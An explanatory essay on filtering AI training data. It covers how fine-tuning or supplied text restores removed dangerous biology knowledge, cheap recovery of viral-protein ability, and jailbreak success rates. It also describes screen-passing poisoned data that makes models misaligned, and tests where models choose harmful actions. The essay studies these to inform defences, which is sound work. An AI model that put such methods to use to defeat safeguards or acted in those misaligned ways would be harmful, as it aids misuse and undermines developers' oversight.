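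The test was easy by design. Finding an answer in a paragraph is much simpler than carrying out a plan based on twenty papers, and these models were too small to test on the harder task. O'Brien's team also pointed out that someone who can supply the right paper, or let the model search for it, could usually read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring with a more capable model, which could explain a paper its user can't follow.

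Another safeguard, circuit breaking, stopped the models from using the abstracts. It is a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. Filtering held up well against fine-tuning and circuit breaking did not, so the two worked better together. But no combination of safeguards withstood someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text. The company could train one filtered model and give only vetted researchers access to a library of dual-use papers. If the filter has removed harmless pages on vaccines, the company can also supply those without retraining the model.

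### Why restoring a protein model cost 80 dollars

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can put the removed material back permanently by fine-tuning. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, in which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured what this takes. A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a language model learns from text. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins.

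Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and almost no worse at predicting others. The drop was greater for larger models, because viral data helped the unfiltered versions more as their size increased.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the computing cost for the group of viruses on which performance was slowest to recover. The researchers estimated this cost at 47 to 79 dollars for the largest model, and the other figures are based on the same rate and the amounts of computing they report.

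| Model size | Cost of full recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million parameters | Less than 15 cents |
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

The 650-million-parameter model needed about a third as much computing to recover proteins from the viral pathogens of greatest concern as it did to recover the slowest group.

O'Brien's text models seem much more durable, since they stayed well behind the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars, so the price of the attack can't explain that durability.

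One reason is that the attack on the protein models used more data. It had half as many steps, but each step covered about eight times as many tokens. Assuming the usual six calculations per parameter per token, the largest protein model needed roughly 800 million to 1.3 billion tokens to recover, while O'Brien's attack on the text models stopped at 305 million. The text models might also have recovered if the attack had gone on longer.

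The tests also measured different things. Maiwald and colleagues mostly tested how well a model predicted viral sequences, the same task it had been fine-tuned on. Their test of mutation effects also relied on those sequence predictions. O'Brien's team tested factual questions, which a model needs more training to answer. When Glarou and Jaggi tested how well filtered text models predicted medical papers, the models caught up after about 100,000 tokens, whether they had 113 million parameters or 1 billion. By this measure, filtering was less durable for text than for proteins.

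Answers to factual questions can mislead too. O'Brien's team tried to strengthen its filter by adding documents with false information about dangerous biology, but these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. They can't have taught the models the right answers, so the team suspected that the models had become better at guessing from the style of the questions. A rise in scores after fine-tuning may therefore overstate how much knowledge has returned.

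The supply of data also matters. Anyone can download viral protein sequences from public databases, already sorted by virus, whereas experts had to pick out the papers and write the questions for WMDP. The 80 dollars covers only computing, not finding the data or learning how to fine-tune a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data are public and the model is open, filtering slows or deters people but does not block them. It notes that retraining such a model has historically taken time and skill, but coding agents can now do much of that work.

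Some of the lost ability came back without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it made up 63% of its original deficit on viral proteins in one set of tests and 33% in another. An unfiltered model also improved after the same fine-tuning, so the filtered model remained behind. This transfer had limits. Removing only some families of viruses did little harm to predictions about the others, which suggests that the models mostly needed to see a family to learn its sequences. Scale, a company that supplies and tests AI training data, found in a joint study with several universities and safety groups that harmful knowledge may survive in the hidden layers of filtered models like Evo 2, where common techniques can recover it.

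Safe data had a larger effect on the image models. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each of them on a small set of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe. The filtered model's rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, a bigger increase than in any other model trained on about 8 million pictures. The researchers think the fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, which would make unsafe scenes easier to recognise. Fine-tuning O'Brien's text models on Wikipedia text did not restore any biology knowledge.

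### Text written to pass the screen

Occasionally the person writing a text knows about the filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an Anthropic study by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) described harmful examples that had little or no effect on a model by themselves but changed its behaviour once researchers mixed them with clean ones.

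Both were experiments on fine-tuning data, and neither shows that anyone has done this to a commercial model. But they do show that the usual filter, which scores documents one at a time, can miss an effect that comes from many documents together. Training a test model on only the suspicious examples might not reveal the effect either, so a developer would also have to test the model trained on the full mixture.

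### Which of these did older filters face?

Planted text is the closest parallel to spam, because its author has a goal, can learn from what gets through the filter, and can try again. But a spam filter's owner learned of each failure when a user deleted the message as spam, while a developer may not notice planted text until the finished model misbehaves.

A forum moderator who discovers a new spelling of a blocked word can block it the same day, but when a developer discovers a spelling that a training data filter missed, the current model has already learned from the text, and fixing the filter helps only the next one. The developer does have one advantage, which is that ordinary authors don't respond to the fix by inventing another spelling, as forum users trying to evade a block may do.

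Filtering training data doesn't stop someone from putting the removed text in a prompt, just as a school's web filter doesn't stop a student from reading a blocked page on a phone. Fine-tuning is more like uninstalling the filter on a home computer, except that it takes more work, which favours the developer. A teenager who uninstalled a web filter got back every blocked page at once, whereas someone who fine-tunes a filtered model has to find the material and train the model on it.

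A model might infer removed material from the pages that remain. Web filtering had no equivalent problem, because a web filter only had to keep a page off a screen. If a student worked out what a blocked page said from permitted ones, nobody counted that as a failure of the filter. A filter for dangerous knowledge is meant to keep the model ignorant, so it fails if the model works out the answer. Catching more of the dangerous pages would not help, because the model would be learning from pages the filter was right to keep. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to remove harmless pages on purpose.

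## Can removing harmful text make a model behave worse?

Blocking a page doesn't affect a web filter's ability to recognise that page again. Filtering training data, however, changes the model, which developers later rely on to recognise abuse, refuse dangerous requests and avoid insulting people. A model trained on no abuse may be bad at all three.

### Producing abuse and recognising it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of data. For the toxicity tests, they took C4 without its word-list filter applied, scored the pages for toxicity with Perspective, and removed those above one of five thresholds. They then gave each model prompts likely to draw out toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and measured its accuracy.

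As the filter became stricter, models wrote less toxic text but also became worse at recognising it. A model whose training data had lost its *least* toxic pages was the best at recognising toxic text on every dataset. The fine-tuning examples, which were the same for all the models, did not make up for what the filter had removed.

Strict filtering also lowered scores on questions that had nothing to do with toxicity:

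| Pages removed | Training data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Having less text may explain some of the loss, but not all of it, because a quality filter that kept only 73% of the data raised the average by 1.2%. The pages that Perspective scored as highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as the average C4 page, and they scored higher for quality than the least toxic pages. A strict toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, well-written text.

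### Are models trained on abuse easier to correct?

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining, so its behaviour after correction matters more. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

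They corrected the model mainly by steering. They found directions in its internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic side while the model was writing. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores for the output, from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages its general ability.

| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
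|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged it more. But even with weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering, and it also had lower loss.

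How much the 4chan data helped depended on the method used to reduce toxicity. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought toxicity down to 27.5 in the model trained with 10% 4chan data, compared with 38.9 in the model trained without it. With ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were nearly the same, at 37.6 and 39.3. Toxicity in the steered models began to rise again when the share of 4chan data exceeded 10%. Li and colleagues also tested the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

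They think the explanation is crowding. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement value of 0 means that a concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns, rare patterns were the most entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added examples of them. If insults share a direction with slang, steering a model away from insults will also steer it away from slang. Adding more insults to the training data may separate the two.

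This is good evidence that including some abusive text in the training data can help when correcting the model later. It is weaker evidence that ordinary filters do harm, because the experiment added extreme text to a cleaned corpus. The pages that filters remove by mistake, such as those on sexual health, are very different from 4chan posts.

### Learning to refuse

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested something closer to the choice that developers face. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They gave the models standard safety training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

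| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of text rated 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on text rated 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Adding lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Deleting everything but the safest text made the model slightly worse. The rewritten text kept the subject but added context. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The improvements could come from exposure to harmful subjects, the examples of good behaviour, or both, because every step added both.

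*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* seems to show that filtering can instead make it easier to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Rathi and Radford took models with 1.8 billion parameters, some of them trained on text filtered to remove medicine, and taught them to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. On new questions of both kinds, the model trained with token removal, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones.

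Only that version did better. A model that had seen the medical words without learning to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The one trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell the two apart.

Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the work on toxicity. A filtered model can refuse a medical question just by detecting words it was never trained on. That doesn't work for abuse, because most insults consist of words that also appear in harmless text. They tested this explanation by checking whether the filtered models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The models had difficulty, presumably because both subjects were equally unfamiliar. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard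 to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

### Knowledge and tendencies

*Deep Ignorance* proposes a broader explanation for why its filter kept biology knowledge out of a model even after long fine-tuning, while Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful text could backfire. It suggests that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which require no special information.

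The team tested half of this idea on two of Maini's models, one filtered for harmful text and one not. When they filled the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model was substantially easier to steer into harmful behavior. When they fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model resisted only slightly better. Both models are small, and the biology experiments they are compared with also differ in model size, data and method of attack.

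Several results don't fit this distinction neatly. Longpre's filters reduced toxic output, even though toxicity is a tendency. Rathi and Radford's document filter removed knowledge but also made refusals harder to teach. The protein models in the UK institute's study lost an ability that depended on specialised data, but recovered it for under 80 dollars of computing.

The distinction works better as a claim about how easily someone can bring a behaviour back. A model that lacks facts about a virus can't produce them until somebody supplies them. Filtering out abuse can make a model politer by default, but the model still has the vocabulary and grammar for abuse, so a few examples in a prompt may be enough to bring it back.

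The hypothesis also concerns knowledge that is both precise and rare, and an experiment could test which property matters. Researchers could invent facts, such as the chemistry of an imaginary mineral, and a habit, such as mocking people from an imaginary town. They would put each into 1,000 documents in one corpus and a million in another, then filter out 98% of those documents. If the kind of material matters, the facts should stay out of the model and the habit should be easy to restore, whichever corpus is used. If rarity matters, both should be easy to restore where 20,000 documents remained and stay out where only 20 did. A control that removed the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of any change came from having less data.

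### Removing stories about misbehaving AI

Filtering also had some effect on a tendency in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, who removed text about AI from a model's training data. They removed any document containing a term that was enough on its own, such as the name of a fictional machine like Skynet, the name of an AI company, or a technical term like "LLM" or "transformer". Other terms on their list counted only in combination, when a document mentioned something like a robot and contained a word from a second group, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals".

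They wrote the list by hand and aimed to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. To do this, they accepted low precision. The removed documents included a news story about a public hearing on military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. A list that bans "transformer" could also catch pages about electrical equipment.

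The filtered model chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered one, but the usual fine-tuning for safety and helpfulness closed much of that gap. The table includes models also trained on invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. In the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the prompt |
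|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4% | 16% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples only at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones. With the good examples included, filtering made no consistent difference after fine-tuning. Many of the invented documents describe an AI system considering the harmful action and rejecting it, so they also show the model what misbehaviour looks like. The filtered model may have lacked this information. Before fine-tuning, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on a test of manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. The researchers think it had little idea how an AI system should behave and answered more or less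 at random.

The strangest result, in the fifth row, is that spreading bad examples throughout pretraining left the model better behaved after fine-tuning than adding none. This resembles Li's finding that early exposure to abusive text makes abusive output easier to correct. Adding the same kind of text only at the end made the model behave worse, so timing seems to matter.

The good examples worked in the main test, but they closely matched the situations in it. The effect did carry over to questions from a textbook that the researchers had held back. Stories about kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice made all the models misbehave more widely, whatever their pretraining data.

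Later studies differ on how long such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) surveys work on adding documents late in pretraining. It reports that one group found the benefits persisted through further training by trial and error. Another found that the benefits tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason, and that the added documents brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations or tasks. Tice's experiment did not include reasoning training, which is now standard for leading models.

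A word list finds text *about* misbehaving AI, which isn't necessarily the text that causes misbehaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model read fine-tuning data and predict which failures the data would cause. Removing the examples it flagged improved answers to multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. Screening a pretraining corpus this way would take far more compute, because it is much larger than a fine-tuning dataset.

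### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep harmful text and label it, so that the model learns what abuse looks like and that it is abuse. Maini and colleagues trace the idea to Korbak and colleagues, who in 2023 trained small models on text together with scores for how well it matched human preferences. The researchers could then ask the models for the preferred kind of text. These models were less toxic than ones corrected by fine-tuning alone.

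Maini's version inserts a warning marker at random points in harmful passages, so that markers make up about 5% of the passage, and never inserts it in safe text. When the finished model writes, it drafts several continuations at once. At each step, the software checks how likely the model is to produce the marker next in each draft, discards the half of the drafts where the marker is most likely, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

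Adding the markers and this check to the rewritten text, refusals and lessons cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training from 20% to about 8%. When the researchers introduced the markers only during fine-tuning, the share was about 30%. They concluded that the markers have to be introduced early. But the model that got them late seems to have had standard pretraining, without the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

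Li and colleagues tested two simpler labels by placing either a toxicity score or a sentence stating whether the passage was toxic before the passage. On one set of prompts, the score cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and the sentence cut it to 19.0. On another set, the labels barely helped, lowering toxicity from 31.2 to 28.3 with the score and 30.1 with the sentence.

The best time to start safety interventions may depend on how the developer uses the labels. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares models that trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining before the interventions began. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining often produced the most robust models. When the software steered the model away from harmful drafts, starting immediately worked better.

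Labelling is a poor substitute for deletion when the target is dangerous knowledge, because the model still learns it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the check for warning markers. If a page on contraception is wrongly flagged and then labelled rather than deleted, the model still learns the facts, but it also learns to associate them with a warning, and the software that checks for warnings may then steer it away from a correct answer.

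## Who writes the lists, and can anyone check them?

Someone has to decide which pages count as harmful before they can be deleted or labelled. For web filters, a private company usually made those decisions and kept them secret. The Student Press Law Center's *Court rules Harvard researcher does not have First Amendment right to decode* (2003) reports that N2H2, which sold the filter Bess, had the largest share of the market. N2H2 encrypted its list of blocked sites, and its licence forbade buyers to look inside, so schools and libraries were enforcing a list that their own staff couldn't read.

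Vendors had a commercial reason to keep their lists secret, since a list took years to compile and a rival could have copied it in minutes. Publishing a list of pornographic sites would also have helped teenagers find the sites it was meant to block.

### The legal right to look

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal in the United States to break a technical lock, such as encryption, on a copyrighted work. The Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions for three years at a time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* records that one of the first two, granted in October 2000, covered the lists of websites that filtering software blocks.

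Manuel and Yeh (2007) explain in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* that exceptions like this one let a person break a digital lock but not make or distribute tools for breaking it. A researcher who had decrypted a list could not legally pass the decryption software to a colleague who wanted to check the results. The exception also did not override a licence or trade secret law.

Benjamin Edelman, the libraries' expert in the CIPA case, ran into these limits in 2002. After N2H2 refused to give him a copy of its list, he planned to decrypt it with his own software and publish what he found. In *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc*, he says the company might sue him for breaking the licence, infringing copyright, breaking the 1998 act and misusing trade secrets. The ACLU asked a federal court to rule in advance that he could go ahead, arguing that "consumers have a right to know what they're really buying".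 In a financial filing quoted by The Harvard Crimson (2002), N2H2 said it would assert all its legal rights if he violated the licence.

Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case in April 2003 because, according to the law firm Duane Morris, he did not consider the dispute ripe for a decision. He also addressed the merits. *Judge tosses out ACLU lawsuit over DMCA and filtering software* (McCullagh, 2003) quotes his view that no plausible constitutional interest outweighed N2H2's right to protect its property from "an invasive and destructive trespass". Edelman could find out whether his research was legal only by doing it and waiting for the company to sue.

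The Librarian renewed the exception that October, thanks in part to the campaigner Seth Finkelstein, according to The Register (2003). The U.S. Copyright Office's new wording covered only commercially marketed filters. The six exceptions the Librarian granted in 2006 did not include filter lists. Manuel and Yeh report that an earlier exception gave applicants no advantage, because they had to prove substantial harm again each time. To keep the exception, somebody would have had to decrypt lists and find serious mistakes in them every three years.

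Kaiser's researchers showed that a tester can measure overblocking without reading the list, by trying pages one at a time. But this method only covers subjects the tester thinks of, so finding a mistake that nobody suspected requires the whole list.

### Two lists that readers uncovered

In 1998 the Church of Scientology mailed its members a CD for building websites about their faith. The church didn't tell them that the CD also installed a filter, which critics named Scieno Sitter. It blocked pages containing certain keywords and disconnected users from chat rooms when those words came up. Critics who cracked the program found that the keywords included terms from the church's confidential teachings and the names of several hundred participants in an online discussion group about Scientology. A spokesperson answered that members had asked for protection from hostile material. Some may have,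 but members who didn't know about the filter couldn't object to entries on its list.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British watchdog, has a much better reason for secrecy. Internet providers use its list of web addresses to block sexual images of children, and publishing the list would help people find the images. On 5 December 2008 the foundation added a Wikipedia article about a 1976 rock album whose cover showed a naked child. To apply the block, the providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared servers. Wikipedia could no longer tell one British reader from another, so it stopped most of them from editing anonymously. Wikipedia's volunteers investigated and traced the problem to the block. Four days later the foundation removed the entry, citing the image's age and wide availability, though it still thought the picture potentially illegal.

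The foundation had an appeals procedure, and it worked quickly once people knew about the block. They knew because the block had an unintended side effect on one of the world's most popular websites. A wrong entry for an obscure site might have stayed on the list for years.

### Public lists that few people check

The two lists used longest in AI training have always been public. Shutterstock wrote its list for search suggestions, but the list reached many models through C4. For example, Meta took 15% of the training data for its first LLaMA model from C4, so the list's mistakes affected that model even though Meta had not run the list on those pages itself.

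RefinedWeb takes its list of blocked addresses from the University of Toulouse, which compiles it for schools and other institutions that filter their networks. Hugging Face also used the list for FineWeb, a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens released in 2024. A network administrator who finds a wrong entry can unblock the site the same day, but a site the list removes from FineWeb is missing for everyone who trains on the corpus, and they may not know that the Toulouse list is the reason.

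Anyone can download both lists, but someone has to read the entries to find the mistakes. RefinedWeb's developers found large blogging platforms on the Toulouse list by looking at the entries with the most matches. C4's developers could have read Shutterstock's list of about 400 entries in a few minutes, and the likely damage to medical pages would have been fairly obvious.

RedPajama-V2, a corpus that the company Together released in 2023, records how many of Shutterstock's words each page contains and whether its site is on the Toulouse list, but leaves users of the data to decide what to remove. A researcher can then compare what different rules would remove without rebuilding the corpus.

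Reuse can also make a filter harder to trace. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project to train language models, assembled 25 trillion tokens from 152 existing datasets. Most of the text came from a handful of organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia and Hugging Face. Anything their filters removed is missing from Marin's copies too. The team publishes its code and a register of every dataset's origin, usually down to the exact version, so an outsider can trace a missing page back to the organisation that dropped it. Tracing it any further depends on what that organisation published.

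### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier, who compared seven filters on the same web pages, also surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. They chose the models mainly from public rankings and searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias". They found eight approaches to harmful text:

| Approach | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only collections that researchers already trust | BERT |
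| Document seeding | Collect pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users recommended | GPT-3 |
| Quality filter | Keep text that resembles a chosen reference | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that scores as abusive | Olmo |
| Rules | Remove text that matches a word list or other simple rule | T5 |
| Address list | Remove text from listed sites | Falcon |
| People in the loop | Have people choose sites or label examples | BLOOM |
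| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own standards | Gemini |

Only some of these descriptions would let an outsider repeat the filtering. The Gemini and Gemma reports are too vague for that. Gemini's report says its developers remove harmful content "based on our policies". Gemma's mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers", which could describe almost any filter.

The survey describes a rise and fall in openness. Developers of the first models, such as BERT, hardly considered harmful text. After critics drew attention to it around 2021, some developers published their filters and the results. More recent reports still follow the standard templates for documenting a model but, with exceptions such as Dolma, fill them with generalities.

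The survey lists ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention any such filtering. This overstates how many developers were silent about it. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other organisations' models, so their developers had no pretraining corpus to filter. And OpenAI did describe a filter for GPT-4, in the system card it published with the model in 2023. It used classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic text, but did not publish the list, the threshold or the number of documents removed.

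Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gives slightly more detail. Meta blocked sites known for adult content, sites ranked as harmful under its own safety standards and sites with a lot of personal information. To catch adult sites that the address lists had missed, it counted "dirty words", citing the paper that introduced C4. The citation suggests that Meta used Shutterstock's list or something like it, but the paper doesn't name the list or say how many matches led to removal. The number matters as much as the list, because removing pages with a single match, as C4 did, would have a very different effect from removing only those with twenty.

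Developers can be precise about filtering when they want to be. The *Beam Model Technical Report* devotes pages to filters for quality. Its developers calculated that a standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in their mathematics, programming and science pages, or about 1.8 trillion tokens, so they wrote separate rules for each subject. This is a good measurement of overblocking. The report's overview of safety gives the filter for harmful content only half a sentence, which says that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information). Developers probably have less incentive to measure what this filter wrongly removes, because losing a page on sexual health doesn't usually lower a model's test scores the way losing a page of mathematics does.

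Some of the most consequential findings never reach a technical report. In 2026 an Anthropic employee who works on misuse wrote on X that the company had considered filtering out knowledge of chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. The employee said that narrow filters had little effect and that broad ones would probably have had to remove much of ordinary biology and chemistry. This account is less encouraging than the company's published experiment. A *Deep Ignorance* co-author replied with questions that anyone would need answered to judge the claim: whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from smaller ones.

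Outsiders who try to assess the whole industry have the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that there is limited evidence of how well these work in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering as a common way its members limit what a model can do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists filtering as one of five current safeguards against the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Although filtering is now a recognised safety measure, the public has no figures for what it removes from the training data of most commercial models.

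### What China and the European Union require

China is unusual in requiring developers to have a blocklist. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets out what a company should do before offering a generative AI service to the public. Its main numbers are these:

| Subject of the check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each source of data | Reject it if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
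| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries covering 17 kinds of risk, with weekly updates |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 96% of 4,000 or more random items must pass |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 98% of a random tenth must pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | It must refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | It may refuse at most 5% |

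The 17 kinds of risk include pornography and ethnic hatred, but also subverting state power and harming the country's image. Developers have to filter the training data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. Weekly updates make sense because Chinese internet users are practised at replacing banned words with homophones. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, continues this approach. It is formally voluntary, but services that could influence public opinion have to register with the government, and the regulator expects them to meet the standard.

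Both checks of the training data measure only what the filter missed. A manual check of 4,000 items allows up to 160 failures, but nothing limits how much harmless text the developer may delete. A company that removed every page about a sensitive period of history would do very well on both checks. The limit on unnecessary refusals is a safeguard against overblocking, and few other countries have anything like it. But it applies to the finished model's answers, so a model trained only on the official account of an event can pass by repeating it.

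A company that registers a service has to submit its list of blocked keywords to the regulator. The public doesn't see the list, so the government that required it is the only outsider that can check it.

The European Union requires disclosure but lets developers choose how to filter their data. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The official template calls for a general description of how the developer removed illegal content, and lists blocklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. Developers don't have to reveal trade secrets, so it might be enough to say that they used keyword lists and classifiers.

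The template also includes a list of the largest websites in the training data, generally the top 10% by amount of text. The list helps readers find out what went in, but it leaves out sites that a filter removed or the crawler never visited. Developers can omit a filter for dangerous but legal knowledge, such as published virology, from the summary because the relevant question covers only illegal content. Regulators can demand more detailed documentation, including how the developer selected and filtered the data, but they don't have to publish it.

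*Position* (2026), which argues that safety researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, explains why secrecy matters more for pretraining than for later stages. Anyone who runs a model can filter its answers, but changing what it learned in pretraining takes enormous computing power and expertise. Few organisations could misuse pretraining this way, but they include governments and the largest companies. Filtering at this stage also has a deeper effect, because it changes what the model knows. China's rules apply the same tools to pornography and to political speech, so the concern is not just hypothetical.

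### Checking a filter without publishing what it removed

The obvious remedy is to publish everything, and there is a good general case for it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues that open tools let outsiders find faults and let different cultures apply their own standards. It cites the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reports a consensus among security experts that publishing defensive tools does more good than harm, partly because attackers often get them anyway.

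This argument works well for word lists and for filters aimed at offensive text. Ordinary web authors aren't trying to evade a training filter, so publishing the list does little to weaken it. Publishing the pages that C4's list removed did little harm, because most were already on the open web, and people know about the lost medical and legal text only because those pages were published.

Dangerous knowledge is different, because someone could undo the filter by fine-tuning the model on the discarded documents. Those documents may already be public, but a developer who published the collection would save an attacker the work of finding them.

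The more precise the filter, the less work an attacker would need to do to find useful documents in a published discard pile. Going by Llama's labels, only about 11% of what the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed contained the target knowledge, so an attacker would have to search through about eight harmless documents for each useful one. If the filter were perfectly precise, the discard pile would be a clean training set for the attacker. Discard piles from imprecise filters are therefore the least dangerous to publish, and they are also the ones that most need inspection.

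Removed pages are also hard to hide when everything else is published. If a developer releases the final corpus and the code for every step except the safety filter, anyone with enough computing power can download the same Common Crawl snapshots, run the other steps and see which pages are missing. Scrambling the addresses of the removed pages before publishing them wouldn't help, since an attacker could scramble every address in Common Crawl the same way and look for matches. To keep the removed pages secret, the developer also has to withhold part of the corpus or the pipeline, which makes the rest harder to check.

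A small random sample gives away much less. *Deep Ignorance* prints 100 of its listed terms and twelve removed documents, but twelve documents can't establish an error rate. If a reader judges $n$ randomly chosen removals and a share $q$ of them belong to the target, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 400 documents and a precision of 11%, the margin of error is three percentage points. The sample would contain about 44 target documents out of nearly four million, far too few to retrain a model. If the filter targets proxy knowledge, a developer could publish them. For real weapons information, publishing even one might be too many, so the developer could publish the harmless removals, which are the evidence of overblocking, and give only a count of the others. Someone independent of the developer should draw the sample, because the developer could otherwise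 keep drawing until the results looked good.

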